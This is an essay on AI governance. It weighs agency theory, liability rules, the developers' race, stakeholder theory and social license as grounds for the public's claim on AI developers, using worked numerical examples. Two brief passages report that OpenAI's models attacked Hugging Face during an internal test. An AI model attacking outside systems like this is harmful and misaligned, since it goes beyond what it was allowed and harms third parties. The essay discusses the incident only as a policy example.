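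A defender of agency can fairly reply that agents in the legal sense are different, since a trustee who has accepted the job owes care as part of it and can't demand a bonus for not being reckless. But that duty depends on accepting the job, and the six conditions suggest that developers have not done so.

### Making liability reach further

The example assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would owe nothing. In deciding whether to be careful, it would compare the $2 billion cost of care with 10% of whatever it could be made to pay, so the threshold would fall from $33 billion to $20 billion. But a negligence rule works only if a court can establish how carefully the developer behaved, which strict liability does not require.

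In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to hold AI companies liable for disasters that would cost more than they could pay. Courts would treat training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts would also award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that a company would pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster in advance, while it still has the money.

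In the example, $80 billion of a $100 billion disaster would go uncompensated. Suppose a careless developer also has a 50% chance of a small accident that serves as a warning, a careful one has a 20% chance, and the small accident and the disaster never happen in the same year. If a court adds $16 billion in punitive damages to each small accident, the careless developer's expected bill rises by $8 billion and the careful one's by $3.2 billion. Ignoring compensation for the small accident itself, the developer again compares $6 billion for being careful with $10 billion for being careless, but it never has to pay more than $20 billion at once.

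This depends on smaller accidents coming first as warnings, because a developer whose first accident is its worst would never have faced the extra penalty. It also requires judges and juries to estimate how much worse an accident might have been, which even specialists would dispute. The US Supreme Court has indicated that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages to reach ten times the compensation, so the smaller accident would have to cause about $1.8 billion in damage to support a $16 billion award.

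Compulsory insurance, which Weil also favours, addresses the shortage of money directly. If a developer must buy $100 billion of cover, and its insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $4 billion with care and $10 billion without. The developer again has an incentive to take care, and victims get paid. American nuclear operators work under a related scheme, in which each plant carries private insurance and the whole industry contributes if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. But insurers have their own hidden-action problem. If the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, both pay the same premium, and spending $2 billion on care doesn't lower the developer's premium. An insurer would want to inspect the testing before quoting a price, and it might not quote one at all for a loss this large with so little history.

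With a corrective tax, the state charges developers for risk before anything goes wrong. It could collect $10 billion from the careless developer and $4 billion from the careful one, whatever happened afterwards, so a developer's inability to pay for a disaster would no longer matter. Any difference above $2 billion would work. But the state would have to observe how careful each developer was. A flat tax on computing power is easier to collect and might slow the whole industry, but two developers who trained the same model would pay the same tax even if one had skipped the testing.

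Someone would also have to trace the harm to its source. Victims may lose in court because they can't show which company's model was involved or how it caused the damage. If their chance of winning were below one in three, even the developer that can pay the full $100 billion would skip care, because the expected damages would be too low. Defenders of agency theory can therefore give up the claim that the public is a principal and still argue, with good reason, that hidden action undermines the critics' remedies too.

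### The race

Both framings so far involve a single developer. But several companies compete to build frontier models, and a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

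A company might want to pace its work and still not do it. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace their work or race. If both pace, each makes $10 billion. If both race, each makes $6 billion, because the risk of a costly accident rises. If only one races, it makes $14 billion and the other makes $3 billion. Each company makes more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and make $6 billion, even though both would prefer the $10 billion they would make if both paced.

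In this example, racing is in each company's interest even if each knows everything about the other's models and plans, and outsiders can watch both. Economists call this a collective-action problem. In agency theory, a principal with full information can write a contract that controls the agent, but that doesn't help here because nobody has a contract with both companies. Information does become useful once the companies try to agree to slow down, because each will want proof that the other has done so. If they face the same choice every year, they might even keep to a slower pace without a formal agreement, because each can threaten to race again if the other does.

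The companies' behaviour in late 2026 mostly fits this pattern. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By 30 November, according to VandeHei and Allen, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei published a second essay that day, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and OpenAI published its call for limits on superintelligence the same day.

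Anthropic's share prospectus reveals more than the essays, since a company has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators embedded in the company whatever its rivals do, but thinks the rest of the pacing plan is pointless unless the whole industry takes part. The prospectus also says that using AI to build better AI is central to the business, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

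A developer will sometimes slow down alone. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks at some loss to itself, and Amodei says the company has also pushed back its release schedule. But developers seem unwilling to slow down indefinitely while others catch up.

AI developers may also be legally unable to agree among themselves to slow down. Rauterberg points out that antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to stop competing, and that managers who fix prices can go to prison. Price competition is also a collective-action problem for firms, but the law deliberately keeps them in it because their customers benefit. An AI race differs in that some of the harm falls on people who are not customers. The law doesn't automatically make an exception for that. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)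 reported an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. These are only allegations, but they give cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer a statute to an informal agreement.

A national statute would not bind foreign rivals. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Beyond that point, governments are in much the same position as the two companies in the example.

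### Who gains from the rules

A sceptic could object that the companies asking for rules already lead the industry. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the state to write rules that suit it. His argument, as VandeHei and Allen relay it, is that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large lab with one family of models can afford and a maker of many small custom models can't. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so compliance would cost it about 0.3% of that quarter's revenue alone. A startup with $100 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on compliance.

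In September Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their appeal as a bid for capture. But a company trapped in a race would also refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a bid for capture.

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a more careful version of the complaint. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and thinks the worst outcomes are likely when a handful of companies compete for market share without restraint. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

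The developers can be both self-interested and sincere here. In the two-company example, a binding rule benefits both developers as well as the outsiders who would have suffered the accident. Suspicion about the companies' motives is a good reason to keep them from writing the rule and to examine whom it burdens, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

### Rules for the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should target large developers instead of particular models or uses. (Ball also designed the certification scheme.) This meets part of Sacks's objection by leaving small companies out. A company would be covered once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, passed a certain amount. They estimate that only five to ten firms in the United States produce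 frontier systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case largely on the problems with the alternative, which is to regulate models by how much training they took. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, which showed that the amount of training was no longer a good guide to what a model could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

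The computing power used in training is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs that the developer restarted, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. If one model invents a better design for the next, it is unclear whether the second should inherit the first one's legal status. Whatever the regulator decides, companies get a new way to stay just under the threshold. A firm's total spending is a cruder measure, but accountants know how to calculate it.

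A rule aimed at the company can also cover conduct that isn't tied to any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and the risk that an insider sabotages safety systems. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a law covering only released products would have applied too late. Banks and insurers already work under similar company-wide supervision because their products change faster than a legislature can list them.

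The paper deliberately leaves open what the rules should require, so it offers a way to decide who is covered more than a remedy. A spending threshold also favours sparing startups over catching every risky model, so it would miss a dangerous model from a small company. Safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note in answer to Sacks.

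### Monitoring comes back

A regulator has to find out whether companies are obeying the rules, whoever those rules cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. The first three are ways of observing what a developer does: risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. The fourth is a speed limit, which VandeHei and Allen describe as a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. The fifth is pacing itself.

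An agency theorist could have drawn up most of this list. A fine for skipping tests won't deter a company if the regulator can't tell that it skipped them, and a speed limit needs someone who can see what the new model is being used for. So the critic who started from the comparison with pollution ends up asking for inspectors inside the companies. This concedes that agency theory is useful for designing regulation, but it makes the developer an agent only in the loose sense that any regulated firm is one.

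The stricter conditions fit the public's relation to legislators and regulators better than its relation to AI developers. Citizens elect legislators, pay them through taxes and can vote them out, and legislators appoint regulators or approve their appointment. These powers are close to a real principal's, though the public exercises them slowly and through intermediaries. If a regulator starts writing rules to please the largest AI companies, the public can call this betrayal in the full sense, because the regulator was supposed to be working for the public.

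## Stakeholder theory: duties to everyone a company affects

Under agency theory, the public has a claim on AI developers because the developers work for the public. Critics who see the public as an injured outsider say it has a claim to compensation or to the protection of a rule. Stakeholder theory bases the public's claim on the fact that a company's decisions affect people. Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), which made the term standard, defines a stakeholder as anyone who can help or hinder a company's pursuit of its purpose, or who is affected by that pursuit. A person can be a stakeholder without signing a contract or appointing anyone. A nurse who has never opened ChatGPT is a stakeholder in OpenAI if its models could take over her job or help somebody shut down her hospital's computers.

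Stakeholder theory holds that managers should weigh the interests of the people a company affects before they decide, whereas an injured neighbour goes to a court or a regulator, often after the damage. Stronger versions of the theory give those people a place in the company's deliberations.

### Three versions

Freeman defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a company or is affected by what it does. The people around an AI developer often meet only one of these conditions.

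| Group | How it can affect a developer | How a developer can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Cancelling, complaining, suing | Good or bad advice, leaked confidences |
| The developer's own staff | Quitting, speaking out | Pay, shares, pressure to cut corners |
| Workers elsewhere | Union action, mostly against their own employers | Better tools or lost jobs |
| Creators whose work went into training | Copyright suits, licensing deals | Unpaid use, competition from imitations |
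| People near data centers | Opposing permits | Water use, noise, electricity bills |
| People who never use AI | Voting | Accidents and misuse, but also new medicines |

In 1995 two business scholars, Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston, complained that writers were using the name "stakeholder theory" for several theories. They distinguished descriptive, instrumental and normative versions. According to the descriptive version, managers spend much of their time dealing with groups whose interests conflict. This is plainly true of AI developers, whose executives have to deal with publishers, power companies and their own researchers, but it doesn't establish what the executives owe any of these groups.

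According to the instrumental version, a company does better if it looks after its stakeholders. Freeman's book mostly takes this view. It opens with an invented executive whose diary is full of protesters, regulators and union leaders, and Freeman promises managers like him a way to get companies "back on the road to success". His main argument uses a game between a company and an advocacy group, each of which can negotiate or play hardball. The game has the same structure as the race between two AI developers. Each side does better by playing hardball whatever the other does, but if both do, a court or a government imposes a solution after a long fight, and both end up worse off than if they had negotiated. But unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, a company and its critics can talk to each other and sign agreements, so Freeman advises managers to negotiate voluntarily.

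This is sensible advice to an AI developer facing a group of novelists with a copyright claim, because the novelists can make a refusal expensive. A translator who is losing customers to a chatbot has much less to threaten with, and a person who never uses AI has almost nothing. The instrumental version thus protects people roughly in proportion to the trouble they can cause the company. Freeman accepted this implication. In *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster quotes the passage where Freeman says that managers in practice have to leave out groups that currently can't do much to the company.

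Only the normative version reliably covers the last row of the table. In this version, each group's interests matter in themselves, so managers should consider them whether or not doing so is profitable. Outsiders will struggle to tell which version a company believes in. In *Ethical Theory and Stakeholder-Related Decisions*, Jones, Felps and Bigley place company cultures on a scale from self-interest to complete concern for others, with "instrumentalist" and "moralist" cultures in between. An instrumentalist developer and a moralist one may test their models equally well until careful testing starts to lose them customers.

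### Managers as everyone's agents

Hill and Jones (1992), in *Stakeholder-Agency Theory*, tried to combine stakeholder theory with agency theory. They treat managers as the agents of all stakeholders, and managers' relations with each group as contracts, many of them implicit. Managers have this role because they alone deal with every group and control the company's decisions. Each group supplies something and expects something in return. Employees supply time and skill, and a town supplies roads and a site. Even the general public is a stakeholder, since taxpayers pay for national infrastructure and expect the company not to make their lives worse.

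The theory keeps much of what is useful in agency theory, including its attention to monitoring. Hill and Jones use it to explain the institutions that police these contracts, such as unions, consumer groups and regulators. They also drop the assumption that anyone with a bad bargain can quickly find a better one, so in their account managers may exploit a dependent group for years.

This works well for an OpenAI engineer or a paying user, but less well for creators. A novelist whose books went into a training set supplied something valuable, but it is odd to call that an exchange if nobody asked her. For people who never use AI, the supposed contract consists of paying taxes they would owe even if AI companies did not exist, and nobody could say how much testing its terms require. Applied this broadly, "agent" means little more than it did in Arrow's loose definition.

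Having many principals is also a problem, because an agent in law follows instructions, and managers can't follow instructions from groups that want opposite things. A lawyer may sometimes act for both the buyer and the seller of a house, but only with their informed consent. Hill and Jones make the agency frame work for groups that trade with a developer, but those groups needed it least because most of them already had a contract.

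### Loyalty to everybody

Goodpaster's article contains the best-known objection to extending managers' loyalty in this way. Goodpaster separates identifying whom a decision affects from deciding what to do about them. Managers can decide strategically, considering other groups only so far as this helps the owners, which Goodpaster calls "business without ethics". Or they can owe every group the loyalty they owe shareholders, as William Evan and Freeman argued in the 1980s. Goodpaster calls that "ethics without business", because loyalty means putting somebody's interests first, and a manager who must put everyone first no longer has a special duty to the owners.

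The objection is a little weaker than it seems. Trustees often serve beneficiaries with different interests, such as a widow who lives on the income from a fund and children who will inherit the capital. The law requires trustees to be even-handed, and this is not usually thought to make their loyalty meaningless. But those beneficiaries share one fund and are identified in the trust document. An AI developer would be dividing its loyalty among investors, users, strangers and perhaps its competitors' employees, without a document that sets out what it owes each of them.

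Shareholders' special position can also be challenged. If legislatures and courts gave directors duties to shareholders because they thought this served society, they can revise those duties when it stops doing so. But this is an argument for changing the law, and it doesn't show whether directors could in practice be loyal to everyone a company affects.

Goodpaster's own solution is more useful for AI. It rests on the legal maxim that nobody can give what he does not have. Investors have no right to expose strangers to serious danger to save a month of testing, so they can't pass that right to the directors who act for them. Directors therefore owe strangers the ordinary duties that everyone has, but they still owe their loyalty to the owners. Critics who compare a careless developer to a polluter hold a similar view.

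### A rate of exchange

Michael Jensen, who co-wrote *Theory of the Firm*, made a more practical objection in 2001. He argued that a manager who must serve many groups, and has no rule for weighing one group's gain against another's loss, can justify almost any decision.

Suppose releasing a model a month early would bring shareholders $200 million and users $300 million, but impose an expected loss of $400 million on everyone else. A manager who counts every dollar equally will release it early, because the gains exceed the losses by $100 million. Another manager might count outsiders' losses one and a half times, perhaps because outsiders never chose the risk, and so decide to wait. Any weight above 1.25 favors waiting. Stakeholder theory doesn't specify the weight, so nobody could prove that either manager had been disloyal.

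Jensen wanted managers to maximise the company's total long-run value. This gives them a single measure, but he acknowledged that it goes wrong where there are externalities, which he left to governments. In the example, the outsiders' $400 million would count only if the company bore some of it through lawsuits, regulation or lost trade. His alternative is therefore weakest on the AI risks that people worry about most.

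Fixed limits are a better reply to Jensen. A rule that outside testers must have six weeks with a model before its release doesn't require the company to weigh competing interests, and an auditor can check whether the company has followed it. The same rule may be too strict for some models and too lax for others. It also protects outsiders without any general duty to consider them, so a legislature could adopt it without relying on stakeholder theory.

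### What pledges have changed

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement by their association, the Business Roundtable, committing them to deliver value to all stakeholders. For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) followed the 128 listed American companies in the group for two years and read more than 600 of their documents.

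At the end of the two years, most of the companies still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first. Many had updated their guidelines during that time, and most of those had kept that commitment. Shareholders at 26 companies proposed measures to put the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said outright that signing the statement had not required any change. The companies also continued to tie directors' pay to the share price, and not to any measure of how stakeholders fared. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was "mostly for show".

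Laws that expressly let companies protect people other than shareholders also seem to achieve little. In an earlier article, *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the same two Harvard scholars examined states with such laws. They found no evidence that companies there protected these people more often than companies without that legal permission, Fortune (2020) reported. Their explanation is that executives' incentives had stayed the same.

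A company could raise wages or pollute less without changing its bylaws, so documents are an imperfect guide to conduct. The signatories were also established companies with ordinary boards. OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately gave their boards more freedom from investors, so stakeholder governance should have its best chance of working there.

### The board as mediator

Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout supplied a theory for such boards in 1999. Investors, employees and suppliers put money and skill into a joint project and can't easily take them out. If they fix everyone's share in advance, some will slack, and if they leave the division until later, they will fight over it. So they hand control to an independent board, which mediates between them and is nobody's agent. The board serves the enterprise as a whole, which answers Goodpaster. The theory also answers part of Jensen's objection, because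 the board can aim to keep the team together without having to maximise a weighted sum.

But keeping the team together can leave very little for anyone outside it. Let $V$ be what the project earns, $\bar u_i$ what each member $i$ could get elsewhere, and $c$ what the company spends on protecting outsiders. Every member stays only if

$$c \;\le\; V - \sum_i \bar u_i.$$

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion, and its staff could get $4 billion elsewhere, its computing supplier $3 billion and its investors $2 billion. That leaves the board $1 billion to spend as it likes. If preventing $20 billion of harm to outsiders would cost $2 billion, the board can't do it without driving away the staff, the supplier or the investors. This is true however large the harm is, because the condition for keeping all three doesn't include harm to outsiders.

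OpenAI's board may have run into this limit in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Microsoft was also an investor in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, calls such groups "superstakeholders" because they supply something the company can't replace and own a share of its future profits. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against greedy shareholders but not against stakeholders with the same motive.

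The chapter notes that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is partly speculative. Employees may also have sincerely thought that dismissing Altman was bad for the mission. Either way, the groups that prevailed were the ones that could leave.

If money is the problem, a company could pay people differently. The chapter suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. Such awards typically pay out after three years, which may be too early for some harms to show, and whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. The chapter also suggests raising money for salaries through low-interest debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Few lenders may care enough about the mission to accept the low return.

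### Loyalty to users alone

Loyalty may be easier to define if a company owes it to one group. In the 2010s the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers owe their clients special duties partly because clients tell them secrets and can't check how they use those secrets. Balkin argued that people depend on online companies in a similar way, so the companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. A company could still make money from personal data but could not use it to betray the people who supplied it.

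The comparison fits a chatbot at least as well as a search engine, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages and then ask for advice.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, two other law professors, replied in 2019 that directors of a Delaware company already owe loyalty to its shareholders. Facebook earned its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, so directors who put users first would have to undermine the business they were running for shareholders. Khan and Pozen also worried that the flattering word "fiduciary" would distract from stronger measures, such as limits on the companies' size and business models.

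Balkin answered that directors may seek profit only within the law, and that a duty to users would be part of the law. This seems right as a matter of legal form. The two duties need not contradict each other, because the duty to users would bind the company, while the duty to shareholders binds its directors. In a company that owns clinics, for example, the directors answer to shareholders while the doctors owe loyalty to their patients. But the commercial conflict remains. A court would have to decide when a chatbot that flatters lonely people to keep them talking becomes disloyal, and the company would have a strong incentive to argue for a lenient standard.

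In 2018 a group of US senators introduced the Data Care Act, a bill along Balkin's lines that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have enforced. It did not become law. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California invokes a different kind of fiduciary duty, which the directors of its nonprofit owe to "public beneficiaries". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that typically only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over such duties, so the agreement gives users no right to sue.

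Even a well-enforced duty to users would protect only one group in the table, and it could hurt the others. A perfectly loyal assistant would help a user defraud pensioners, for example. Lawyers face the same problem, and their professional rules forbid them to help a client commit fraud. An AI company's loyalty to users would need similar limits to protect outsiders, and those limits would not themselves be duties of loyalty.

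### Who could enforce a stakeholder's claim

Board seats would give stakeholders the most power. In Germany's largest companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board and can go to court if the company ignores the election rules. Employees would also be the easiest group to organise at an AI developer, but they may own valuable shares, so giving them seats could add to the pressure for profit. People who never use AI have no membership list and no way to hold an election, so a government would have to choose their representative, and only the government could replace one who did nothing.

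Consultation is cheaper for the company and easier to ignore. Freeman praises utilities that set up panels of consumer advocates and discussed price increases with them before applying to the regulator. The panels had some force because the advocates could still fight the increase at a formal hearing. A developer that consults the public about a new model usually faces no such hearing if it disregards what people say. (Data centers are different, because they often need local permits.)

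An impact assessment requires a company to study, before or while it sells a product, whom the product might harm. Much of the pressure for these studies now comes from shareholders. In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee counted about 55 shareholder proposals on AI in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025, including 14 that asked companies to examine human rights risks more thoroughly. Their own organisation, SHARE, asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, for a human rights assessment of its AI-driven advertising. The proposal won 37.7% of the independent vote but only 14.3% of the total, because some Alphabet shares carry more votes than others. Assuming every insider voted against it, the other shareholders cast only about 38% of all votes.

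Such proposals are usually advisory even when they pass. A statute can give an assessment more force. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that would require assessments for high-risk AI systems, with fines of up to 50 million reais for each violation of the law. Such a law could let a regulator act for people who own no shares.

Directors could also have a duty to consider the interests of everyone a decision affects. This remedy is the easiest to write into law but the hardest to enforce, because a board can record that it considered those interests and then do what it had already planned. Directors of a public benefit corporation must go further and balance those interests against profit, but the people affected can't sue them for failing to do so.

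## Social license: public acceptance as a condition of doing business

Most people who have a claim on a company under stakeholder theory cannot enforce it. The idea of a social license starts from their ability to obstruct the company anyway. A social license is the continuing informal acceptance of a business by the people it affects, as distinct from any legal permit. A company that loses this acceptance may face protests at its gates and years of hearings over its building plans. People can obstruct a company in these ways even if they have no contract with it and its directors owe them nothing. If the public can obstruct AI developers, it may not matter much that the public never hired them.

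### Where the idea came from

Vanclay (2026) shows in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* that the phrase was in use before March 1997, when the Canadian mining executive Jim Cooney is usually said to have coined it. A Shell director used it in a speech in June 1996 and the head of National Australia Bank used it that August, both as if their listeners already knew it. A British inquiry into the future of companies had used "licence to operate" in much the same sense in 1995. Its director recalls hearing the idea in 1992 from a former BP executive, who said it was common in the extractive industries. So the idea may well have come from oil and mining, but earlier than is usually claimed.

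Mining companies had good reason to want such a concept. Sediment from BHP's Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea damaged a long river system, and after years of controversy and litigation the company settled with local landholders in June 1996. That December its deputy chairman, Jerry Ellis, said a company needed a "social licence" to operate successfully. He admitted that BHP had not listened carefully enough to the people who suffered the worst sedimentation, though it had talked to them.

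In 2011 two consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, divided the social license into four levels. At the lowest, a community withholds or withdraws its license, and the company can expect blockades and lawsuits. At the second, acceptance, residents tolerate the project but monitor it. At the third, approval, they are glad to have it. At the highest, psychological identification, they regard the project as partly their own and will defend it against outsiders.

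Residents move from refusing a company to accepting it when they see it as legitimate, for instance because it respects local customs and consults the people they regard as their leaders. They move to approval when they find the company credible, which means it gives honest information and keeps its promises. Full identification with the company requires trust, which usually takes years of making decisions together. A company can also fall back to a lower level. If a data center operator promises a quiet building and then installs loud generators, it loses credibility, and residents may start to ask whether it should be there at all.

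### Fourteen pulp mills

Some of the best evidence that social pressure changes companies' conduct comes from the paper industry. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) asked why some firms clean up more than the law requires. They studied 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that made bleached pulp with the same technology, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. Pulp was a hard test of whether social pressure works, because the industry made profits only intermittently and mills could rarely charge more for a cleaner product.

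The mills did much more than the law required anyway. Nine of them, in the United States and Canada, released on average less than 40% of what their permits allowed for two standard water pollutants. One mill spent $13 million on an odor control system that no law required, because neighbors had been making more than 300 complaints a year. Managers expected goodwill to help them when something went wrong. At one mill, local people trusted the company so much that when Greenpeace considered a campaign there, it got a hostile reception and moved on to easier targets. That degree of trust comes close to Thomson and Boutilier's highest level of social license.

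Managers may not describe their own motives accurately, and the researchers had no way to measure how much pressure each mill was under. I find one comparison more persuasive than the interviews. Two mills in the same American state faced the same laws, but one was much cleaner. The cleaner mill stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. The dirtier mill was the main employer in a small town far from any city. Its parent company was more profitable than average for the study, so a lack of money doesn't explain its record. Watchful neighbors might explain the difference, though this is only one pair of mills.

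People who withhold a social license can enforce their refusal only indirectly, through the law or the market. In 1988 scientists found dioxin, a persistent poison produced by chlorine bleaching, in shellfish near mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace campaigned there and organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, where some of the mills' customers were. The province tightened its rules. Between 1991 and 1998 the highest discharge of chlorinated compounds from any of the province's mills fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7. Discharges fell much less in the United States, where there was no such rule and fewer mills exported to Europe.

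Profits limited how far the mills would go in cutting pollution. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on a mill in North Carolina and cut its chlorinated emissions far below what regulators eventually required. By then pulp prices had fallen, and the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors. Champion sold it in 1999. Smaller firms may feel little pressure to begin with. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, concludes that social pressure on them was generally weak and that traditional regulation remained essential.

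### Permission to build

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, talks about AI in similar terms but uses the word "permission". PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) reports his warning at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI companies would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy if they did nothing useful with it. On 14 June he published an essay on X about the danger of a few models absorbing the expertise of every other business. IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* quotes its central claim: "There is no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries."

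Nadella makes a political prediction that the public won't put up with certain outcomes. He doesn't say that AI companies owe the public anything. The prediction is convenient for him, because Microsoft sells a platform on which other companies can build and adapt their own models.

The public has refused permission most effectively over data centers, the warehouses of computers where developers train and run their models. Residents complain about noise, water use, electricity bills and the non-disclosure agreements that often keep project details secret. The Conference Board's *Rising AI Opposition* cites an estimate that at least 100 localities had paused data center development by early September 2026. By then, New York had enacted the first statewide moratorium, a one-year halt on building data centers that use more than 20 megawatts, and Texas had suspended approvals and grid connections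 until the state completes an audit. At least 15 states had considered similar measures by July. The opposition is not simply partisan, since New York has a Democratic governor and Texas has a Republican one.

Companies have made concessions. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (January 2026), Microsoft promised to pay its way so that its data centers would not raise local electricity prices. Peers points out in *Microsoft’s Proactive Data Center Promises* that the promise covers the cost of new infrastructure as well as power. In June, an interviewer asked Nadella why Microsoft didn't simply pay residents a dividend, and he replied that he was "open to all ideas" (Stratechery, *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*).

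A little arithmetic shows what residents can expect to get. Suppose a fight would delay a data center with probability $p$, at a cost of $D$ to the company, and that moving to another site would cost an extra $M$. A company interested only in money will concede at most

$$\min(pD,\; M)$$

to avoid the fight. If a delay would cost $300 million and has a 40% chance of happening, the company would give up as much as $120 million. But if it can move to the next county for $50 million, it won't offer more than that. A statewide moratorium gives residents more bargaining power because it rules out the next county as well. If the nearest usable site would then cost an extra $200 million, the most the company would concede rises to the full $120 million.

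The formula doesn't include the harm to residents. The limit is the same whether the data center would do $5 million or $500 million of damage to the neighborhood, except that people who expect more damage will probably fight harder. The instrumental version of stakeholder theory has the same weakness.

### What a town can't refuse

A developer needs land, a grid connection and usually a permit to build a data center. Most of the decisions that worry safety researchers require none of these. A developer with enough computing power can train a model, use it internally or release it without asking nearby residents. Residents near the computers would have noticed nothing unusual while OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face.

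Blocking enough data centers would slow training, but it wouldn't give the public any say over how developers use the computing power they already have. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft was short of capacity. He described dividing it among cloud customers, the company's own applications and its research, and turning away some new AI laboratories. When computing power is scarce, the companies still decide how to use it, and they could use less of it for safety testing. A town could try to make longer testing a condition of its permit, but permit conditions normally have to concern the effects of the building itself. A moratorium also treats careful and careless developers alike.

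At the pulp mills, too, people noticed some harms and not others. Anyone downwind could smell a mill, and neighbors got odor controls. Dioxin was more dangerous, but nobody could organize against it until chemists could detect it and the public had heard that it was toxic. Gunningham and colleagues conclude that social pressure may lie dormant where a harm is hard to detect or to trace to a particular business. A missing safeguard on an internal model is harder to detect than data center noise.

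Customers can influence some decisions that neighbors can't. Boycotts hurt the pulp mills partly because dioxin turned up in products people bought, such as diapers and coffee filters. If a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, their parents can cancel the subscription and say why. A boycott over internal testing would be harder to sustain, because subscribers who switched to a rival would have no good way of knowing whether it tested its models any better. The developer might also earn much of its money from businesses that care mostly about price and performance.

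Public anger can also affect developers through legislators, as it did in British Columbia. This is probably the most important route, because a law can cover decisions that no single town or customer can influence. But once a law passes, the developer is obeying that law, and the social license explains only why it exists.

### Use without approval

Americans are uneasy about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center in August, reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. Among adults under 30, it has risen more recently, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The survey also found that 71% of all adults expect AI to reduce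 the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

The first question was about how people feel about AI, not whether they trust OpenAI or Anthropic or think anybody should stop these companies. A patient can be more concerned than excited about an operation and still consent to it. So we can't tell from the survey which of Thomson and Boutilier's levels a developer has reached.

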